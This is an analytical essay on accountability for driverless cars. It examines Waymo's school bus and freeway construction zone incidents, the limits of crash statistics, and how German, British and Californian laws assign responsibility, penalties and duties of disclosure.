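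Each part was reasonable on its own, since a car should let buses through and better predictions should make it safer. The mistake was that moving out of the way could take priority over a legal duty to stay still. The Ford and Stanford principles would forbid this, because they rank explicit traffic rules above keeping traffic moving. Cruise's car made a similar mistake when it moved to clear the road but should have stayed where it was. Cities have good reason to complain about robotaxis that block streets, but a company that responds by making its cars more likely to move needs to be very sure when they must stay still.

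Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company believed the repaired cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. By January the district's count had reached 23, Education Week (2026) reported.

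### The remote assistant's answer

In one of the January incidents, the software stopped the car correctly, but a human's answer led it to drive on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up children in Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

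Investigators have not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have been in a hurry, and each problem would need a different remedy. The car stuck behind a delivery van also had the option of asking a remote assistant. Here, that option risks making the agent a moral crumple zone, blamed for a wrong answer even though Waymo's designers chose to let a single word release a car that had already stopped for a bus.

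Waymo could require a second opinion, or have the car stay put whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the agent says. Either would cause some needless waiting, but waiting a minute behind a parked bus does little harm, whereas a wrong "No" can put a child in front of a moving car. The car should therefore need stronger evidence to proceed than to wait.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus illegally that morning, one of them following the Waymo. A defender of the company could fairly say that its car behaved no worse than the drivers around it and at least stopped before passing.

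On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the January case suggests that some of the later incidents may have a different cause from the one Waymo repaired, though children are at risk either way.

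### Construction zones

Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either not recognised the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

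Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a repair. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It resumed freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 all 3,871 affected cars had the update.

It did not prevent further incidents. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymos later entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a viral video of a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic in all lanes.

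The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The restriction lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The order applies only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

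### One error in three thousand cars

A human driver who misunderstands the school bus law endangers people on their own routes. Waymo's August software release put the same error in more than 3,000 cars in three or four weeks. Errors in a fleet also tend to cluster, because all the cars that encounter the same cones run the same software. Seven human drivers might follow one another into a closed lane, but the seventh would not necessarily misread the cones the way the first did.

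Running the same software in every car also helps the company correct faults. Waymo changed the behaviour of every affected car in 12 days, which policing could not do with human drivers. However, a company has to understand a fault before it can fix it across the fleet, and in both of Waymo's cases similar incidents happened again after the update.

Under American law, a human driver who illegally passes a school bus gets a ticket, while a defective fleet is handled mainly through a recall. A recall addresses an equipment defect rather than a single act by one person, and it doesn't require anyone to admit breaking a traffic law. Waymo owned all the recalled cars and had finished updating them three weeks before it filed the notice in December, so the recall required no further work on any car.

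Before deciding on that recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This is a reasonable way to judge how dangerous the fault was. But a driver cannot get out of a ticket by showing that other people do the same, and a company should not be able to justify its cars' violations by showing that human drivers break the law just as often.

Tickets alone would be no better. The Austin district's fine was $300, so even tickets for all 19 violations it had documented by late 2025 would total only $5,700. That is enough to make a commuter more careful, but it is negligible for Waymo. (California has had to write new citation rules for cars without drivers.) A fine that rose each time the same fault recurred would come closer to treating the fleet as one driver with a record.

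### What the crash comparisons measure

Waymo's main defence is that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. When it announced the school bus recall, the company said it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025), a reduction of about 92%.

Waymo's researchers had published the same percentage earlier in 2025, in a study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to that January. They reported the following reductions compared with human drivers in the same cities:

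| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% |
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% |

The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records. Many minor injuries are never reported to police, so they raised the human injury figures. The size of the reduction depends partly on that adjustment. Serious injuries are easier to compare because fewer go unreported, but they are rarer, so the 85% figure is based on a handful of crashes.

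The differences are so large that errors of this kind are unlikely to explain them. No difference in deaths has been established yet. At the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only two or three deaths over the 200 million miles Waymo has driven, and chance could easily double or halve that number.

A crash rate also leaves out most of what went wrong in the cases above. Passing a school bus does not count as a crash if the car hits nobody. The study covered only surface streets, so it excludes construction zones on freeways. The San Francisco crash would count as one pedestrian injury whether or not the car had dragged the woman, because the figures do not include what a car does after a collision.

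### What a better average can justify

The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

Cruise's record was too short to support this. Quinn Emanuel reports that the woman was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with a Cruise car in more than five million miles. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly lie between one injury per 200 million miles and slightly more than one per million. Waymo has driven far more miles, so its claim to a better average is much stronger, and the argument from averages deserves an answer on its merits.

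If a fleet injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road until it has no faults means that more people get hurt. That is a good reason to allow imperfect cars on the road, but a poor reason to leave a known fault unfixed. Waymo's cars would protect just as many pedestrians if they never passed a stopped school bus, because the benefit does not depend on that fault.

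The harder case is when a repair is not ready yet. In a hypothetical example, a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year, a fault around school buses causes 12, and the repair takes three months. Passengers who cannot get a robotaxi go back to cars with human drivers.

| What the company does for three months | Injuries the fleet no longer prevents | Injuries from the fault avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0 | 0 |
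| Grounds the whole fleet | 25 | 3 |
| Avoids streets near schools at bus times, 2% of its driving | 0.5 | 3 |

A good average safety record is a sound argument against grounding the whole fleet, but not against a narrow restriction. School districts in Austin and Atlanta sought roughly that kind of restriction when they asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. NHTSA wrote to ask the company whether it had done so. California's order is also narrow, because it bars Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

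A fleet's average safety record does not address the complaint of someone injured by a fault. A defender of the fleet could tell an injured child's parents that their child had been safer in a city with these cars than without them. That is a serious reply if nobody knew about the fault, because every new technology has some faults that appear only in use. The reply is much weaker if the company knew, because it could easily have reduced the child's risk further, and the parents can ask why it did not. A human driver with a clean 20-year record would also owe those parents an explanation.

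The average also doesn't show who is protected. Children who take the school bus may never ride in a robotaxi, and most of the pedestrians who avoid injury because of Waymo's cars are not these children.

### Who has the evidence

Outsiders need to know how often a fault happens to judge whether it is rare or has been repaired. NHTSA has this figure for the school bus incidents, but its public summary marks the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but citations depend on someone recording the violation and issuing a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that time.

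The crash comparisons have a similar weakness, because the companies write the reports used for one side. NHTSA can demand more data, and event recorders preserve some of it, but the agency first has to know there is something to ask about. Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

In both cities, outsiders could contradict the company because they had their own evidence. San Francisco's firefighters had found the woman under the car, and city officials had seen the full video. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing the stop arm, so the district could keep counting these passes after Waymo had declared the problem fixed. A cyclist knocked down by a driverless car on an empty street would probably have to rely on the company's recording.

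## Laws that name who must answer: Germany, Britain and California

Legislators can require a company to hand over its cars' recordings, and they can decide before any crash who will pay and who can be punished. Germany, Britain and California have all passed laws of this kind since 2021. In 2020, a group of 14 experts advising the European Commission described much of what such laws would need to cover.

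### The European experts' 20 recommendations

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) makes 20 recommendations on safety, data and responsibility. Jean-François Bonnefon, who chaired the group that wrote it, had worked on the Moral Machine, but the group proposed no ranking of potential victims. It treats a dilemma as the extreme end of ordinary risk management, partly because it is hard to say exactly when one becomes the other. By default, the group accepts what a car does in a dilemma if the car followed its ethical and legal principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. An investigator applying this test to the Cruise crash in San Francisco would examine how the car sped up with a pedestrian in its lane, as well as its late braking.

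To find out who bears too much risk, the group compares the harm that each kind of road user suffers with the time they spend on the road:

relative harm = share of deaths ÷ share of hours on the road

In an invented example, cyclists account for 4% of the hours and 12% of the deaths, so their relative harm is 3. Regulators could require companies to show that their cars reduce this figure, for example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room. The group adds the condition that total harm to other road users must not rise. The fleet in the earlier example would fail this condition if it moved 10 centimetres further from the cyclists it overtakes, because it would spare five cyclists a year but hit ten more oncoming cars.

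The group would let a car break a traffic rule for safety, but not for comfort or efficiency, and only if the car can explain the decision and a court can review it. The Delft researchers' guidelines are looser, since they also let a car depart from strict obedience for comfort and efficiency.

To improve explainability, the group wants companies to describe their systems in language people can understand and to make outcomes traceable. It recommends counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have had to change for the car to act differently. It calls them "a safe and easy way" to investigate a car's behaviour. The experiments on Alpamayo used the same idea, but they were not easy because the answer depended on which changes the researchers tried.

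The most useful part for legislators is a list of five kinds of responsibility. Each can be missing for its own reason.

| Kind of responsibility | What it settles | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Who must do what to prevent harm | The technology is new and nobody has specified the duties |
| Virtue | Whether people are willing and able to do it | Staff lack the skills, or fear for their jobs if they raise concerns |
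| Accountability | Who must explain what happened | Nobody has set up a place to ask |
| Culpability | Who deserves blame or punishment | It is unclear whose mistake it was |
| Liability | Who compensates the victim | The law is incomplete or has loopholes |

The recommendations are not binding. Some repeated what was already European law, such as the ban on forcing people to consent to the use of their data. Others resemble later laws, which were not necessarily based on the group's work. For example, Britain requires safe handovers from car to driver, and a new EU directive is meant to ease the burden of proof for people injured by complex software.

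The recommendations are also too general for an engineer to apply directly. Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, suggest working through them one vehicle function at a time. They illustrate the difficulty with personal autonomy, which can mean that people should be able to override the car or that the car should free them from driving to do other things. Designing for the second meaning tends to remove the controls needed for the first.

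### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's act on autonomous driving came into force on July 28, 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) calls it the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles. A car may operate without a driver once the Federal Motor Transport Authority has approved the vehicle and a state authority has approved the area where it will drive.

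The act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres from outside. The supervisor has to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, but need not watch the car all the time. If the car is stuck behind a delivery van and can only continue by breaking a traffic rule, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The car puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
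2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as crossing the solid line, and sends data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.
4. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse and remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

A human therefore decides whether to cross the line, and an investigator can find out who that was. The car's duty to refuse dangerous orders might also have helped in Austin, where a Waymo asked a remote assistant whether a school bus's signals were active, was wrongly told "No", and drove past the bus. But the duty helps only if the car recognises the danger, and the Waymo may not have, since it asked a human about the signals.

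Germany's parliament gave passengers slightly more control than the government had planned. In the original bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), only the supervisor could switch off automated driving. Under the law now in force, passengers can too, and the car must then stop safely. This partly meets the European committee's idea that people should be able to take back a decision they have delegated.

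The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, must maintain it, check it each day before it sets off, and provide the supervision or delegate it. The maker must assess the risks, protect the car against hacking, train the people who operate it, and formally declare that it meets the technical requirements.

The keeper must also store 13 kinds of data, listed in the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). They include the car's position, speed and acceleration, the state of its software, the weather, and any commands sent from outside. The bill required the keeper to save them whenever the supervisor intervened, the car had an accident or a near miss, the car changed lanes or swerved unexpectedly, or its operation was disrupted. Recording near misses is useful because a fault may show up many times before it hurts anyone. But, like the American and UN rules on recorders, the list omits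 camera images and rejected trajectories.

### What an engineer must build to comply

The German act turns part of the country's 2017 ethics code into law. A car must have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
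- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics. The Library of Congress gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples.

The second requirement means that the perception software must distinguish people from objects, and the planner must choose hitting an object over hitting a person. A car that always brakes in a straight line would be simple to build, but it would probably not comply if it could have saved a pedestrian by steering into an empty parked car. The requirement also settles a doubt about the Ford and Stanford planner, whose general rule, read literally, would forbid scraping the parked car.

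An engineer can meet the third requirement by withholding age and sex from the planner, as the Munich researchers did. This is harder with an end-to-end model, because the network can respond to a pedestrian's height or walk without being programmed to. An engineer could test for this by simulating a scene in which every trajectory endangers someone, replacing an adult with a child in the same position, and checking whether the car's trajectory changes. A few such tests could reveal violations but not rule them out.

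It is less clear whether the car may consider how many people would be injured. TU Braunschweig (2023) states that the algorithm must not use this number, but the bill's wording rules out only weighting by personal characteristics. The Munich planner's total-risk term normally favours endangering one person over five. If TU Braunschweig is right, a company would have to remove or disable that term in such scenes.

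Engineers also need to know when the German clause starts to apply. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars could be more cautious around young children and wheelchair users, whose movements may be harder to predict or whose mobility is limited. The clause allows this because it covers only unavoidable danger to life, so a car may still slow down for a child well before a crash becomes unavoidable. But the car's planning software works with probabilities, and the clause gives no threshold. Someone has to decide whether a 5% chance of a fatal collision on every trajectory already counts as unavoidable danger.

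Companies have had little practice answering these questions. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that as of April 2026 no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit, although many cities were running tests. According to studies and companies, the main reason for the slow start is the lack of common international rules and technical standards, which makes it hard to sell the same car across borders.

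### Britain's responsible company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for the driving. A car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings so that they can intervene if needed, according to the official notes to the act, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). Tesla's Level 2 system would fail this test.

Every approved car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is legally responsible for how the car drives. The entity must show that it is competent, reputable and financially sound. A public register lists the entity for each car. If a car can make a whole journey without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems on the way. One company might therefore be responsible for a robotaxi's driving and another for running the service.

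In other approved cars, someone has to be able to take the wheel when asked. Under the act, this person is the "user in charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. To hand over control, the car must issue a request with a time limit, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The user remains responsible for matters such as parking and tolls. If the car hands over so late that even a careful and competent driver could not have avoided an offence, the user is still immune. This rule protects drivers from becoming moral crumple zones. However, anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user in charge at the time, and may need the car's data to do so.

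The government must publish safety principles designed to make approved cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than matching the average driver, and harder to measure because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest. Waymo, for example, can compare its cars with all drivers in Phoenix but not with the careful ones alone.

No car can be approved until the first version of the principles has passed through Parliament. In June 2025 the transport department asked for evidence on the principles and said it aimed to bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027.

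### Penalties for hiding a danger

The British act is strictest about information. The transport secretary can demand documents from a company, have its staff interviewed and, with a warrant, search its premises. It is a crime to supply false safety information or leave out information that the company must give. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a certain kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

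Each company must also nominate a person who consents to take responsibility for what it tells the government. If the company commits the basic offence, that person is also guilty unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty too if they agreed to the offence or connived in it.

Under rules like these, Cruise could not have safely played a video over a poor connection and let it "speak for itself". Someone whose own liberty or money was at stake would have had a strong reason to mention the dragging.

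The act also encourages people to talk to investigators. If someone answers an official demand for information, prosecutors generally cannot use the answer as evidence against that person, except in cases about false statements. This makes it harder to punish an engineer who admits a mistake, but investigators are more likely to learn of the mistake. That seems a good trade-off if the aim is to prevent the same mistake in future cars.

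For driving offences themselves, the government can order a company to correct the problem, compensate road users or pay a fine. It can base the maximum fine on the company's turnover and add a daily charge until the failure ends. Such fines would matter more to a company with a large fleet than the $300 tickets in Austin. The government must investigate incidents that could lead to these penalties, and it can require police and local authorities to report them, so it does not have to depend on the company to learn of them.

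A victim may still learn very little of what a company explains to the government. The act presumes that officials should withhold commercially sensitive information, and a company could argue that the penalties in its motion planner are commercially sensitive.

### California's notices

Before July 2026, police in California had no practical way to ticket a driverless car. Officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and had to let it go because they had nobody to name on the ticket.

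California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, introduced the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue one to the manufacturer, which must report it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice is not itself a fine, but it matters because the DMV controls the permits that companies need to operate.

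The state used that power four months later, when it barred Waymo from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. The order shows what a company could lose if notices reveal a pattern. Waymo loses far more from being shut out of the state's freeways than from a few hundred traffic tickets. The order does not prove that the notices work, because the DMV can take such a step without them.

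Notices also give regulators evidence from outside the company. But, like tickets, they depend on an officer seeing the violation in person.

### Rules from the United Nations and Washington

United Nations rules mostly concern how authorities approve vehicles. The German authority, for example, approved Level 3 systems from Mercedes-Benz and BMW under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Such approval can make it easier to sell a car in several countries, but it does not determine who compensates a victim. The EU has its own approval procedure for Level 4 vehicles, so far limited to small series of up to 1,500 a year.

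American federal law covers vehicle equipment, crash reporting and recalls, while the states make traffic law and most of the rules on compensation. Under the main federal vehicle safety statute, a company that meets a federal standard can still be sued under state law.

### One crash under three laws

Suppose a software update makes a driverless taxi misjudge cyclists at dusk, and the car breaks a cyclist's leg. Nobody is inside, and the remote staff have done nothing wrong.

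| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist? | The keeper's insurer, whoever was at fault | The car's insurer, if the car caused the crash | The company or its insurer, usually if the cyclist can show negligence or a defect |
| Who may bear the cost in the end? | The maker, if the insurer can prove a defect | The maker or anyone else responsible | The company, or a supplier it can sue |
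| What penalty is most likely? | The vehicle loses its operating permit | The self-driving entity pays a fine or loses its authorisation | The DMV restricts or suspends the company's permit |
| Who must explain, and to whom? | The keeper and maker, to federal and state authorities | The self-driving entity, to the transport secretary | The manufacturer, to the DMV and federal regulators |

The cyclist is best off in Germany or Britain, where payment does not depend on finding the fault in the software. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that in Germany the keeper is liable for harm caused by operating the vehicle unless an outside event, such as a natural disaster, caused it, and that a software failure does not normally count as such an event. The victim can claim directly from the insurer, up to €10 million for injuries. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer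 pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

German insurers often fail to recover their payouts from the manufacturer because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The keeper's premiums then pay for the manufacturer's mistake, and the manufacturer has less financial reason to correct it. The new EU directive, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, should help because it explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in complex cases.

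A cyclist in California has a harder task, because they may need experts to show what was wrong with the software. But a lawsuit can also uncover evidence. The family in the Key Largo case obtained Tesla's crash data only because they sued, while a victim whose insurer pays promptly might never see the data from their crash.

The three systems differ more if the company's tests had already shown the problem at dusk and it had left them out of a required report. In Britain, that omission could be the more serious offence if the cyclist's injury is severe enough. The German authority could revoke the car's permit, and prosecutors could use the general criminal law against a person whose negligence caused the injury. California could suspend the company's permit, and federal prosecutors can act against a false crash report, as Cruise's $500,000 penalty shows. Only the British act names in advance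 an individual who may have to answer for the omission.

### Whether naming a company is enough

One objection to all these laws is that they settle who pays but not who is morally responsible. A company can pay compensation from its insurance and carry on as before. It has no conscience, and its employees may each have made a small decision that looked reasonable. Britain's nominated individual does not solve this problem, because that person answers for what the company tells the government, not for how its cars drive, and could honestly report a dangerous design without committing an offence.

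German law puts a human, the technical supervisor, closer to the driving, but that person may have little to do with the software fault in this crash. Blaming the supervisor for the fault would repeat what happened in Tempe, so the supervisor is liable only for failing in specific duties, such as responding when the car signals a problem. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes letting companies act as technical supervisor too. That would make large fleets easier to run and might protect employees from unfair blame, but the law would no longer guarantee that a human holds the role.

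A defender of these laws can reply that sometimes nobody deserves blame. If engineers tested the update carefully and could not have foreseen the problem at dusk, punishing one of them would make that engineer a scapegoat. Bonnefon and colleagues warn against this, which is why they separate the duty to explain from culpability. The company can owe the cyclist an explanation even when no employee did anything wrong.

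This reply is convincing for faults nobody could have foreseen, but companies also make foreseeable mistakes. Somebody at Uber decided to leave one operator alone in each car, and a law that only determines which company is responsible may never identify that person. The expert group says every organisation involved should have at least one person with enough knowledge and power to be fairly held to account. This adds a requirement of power to the tracing condition, so a safety operator who understands the system's limits but cannot change its design would not qualify.

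None of the three laws fully requires this. Britain could come close by requiring each company to also nominate someone to approve important design choices, such as how long the car may delay braking. That person would need the authority to stop a release, because otherwise they would just take the blame for choices they couldn't block.
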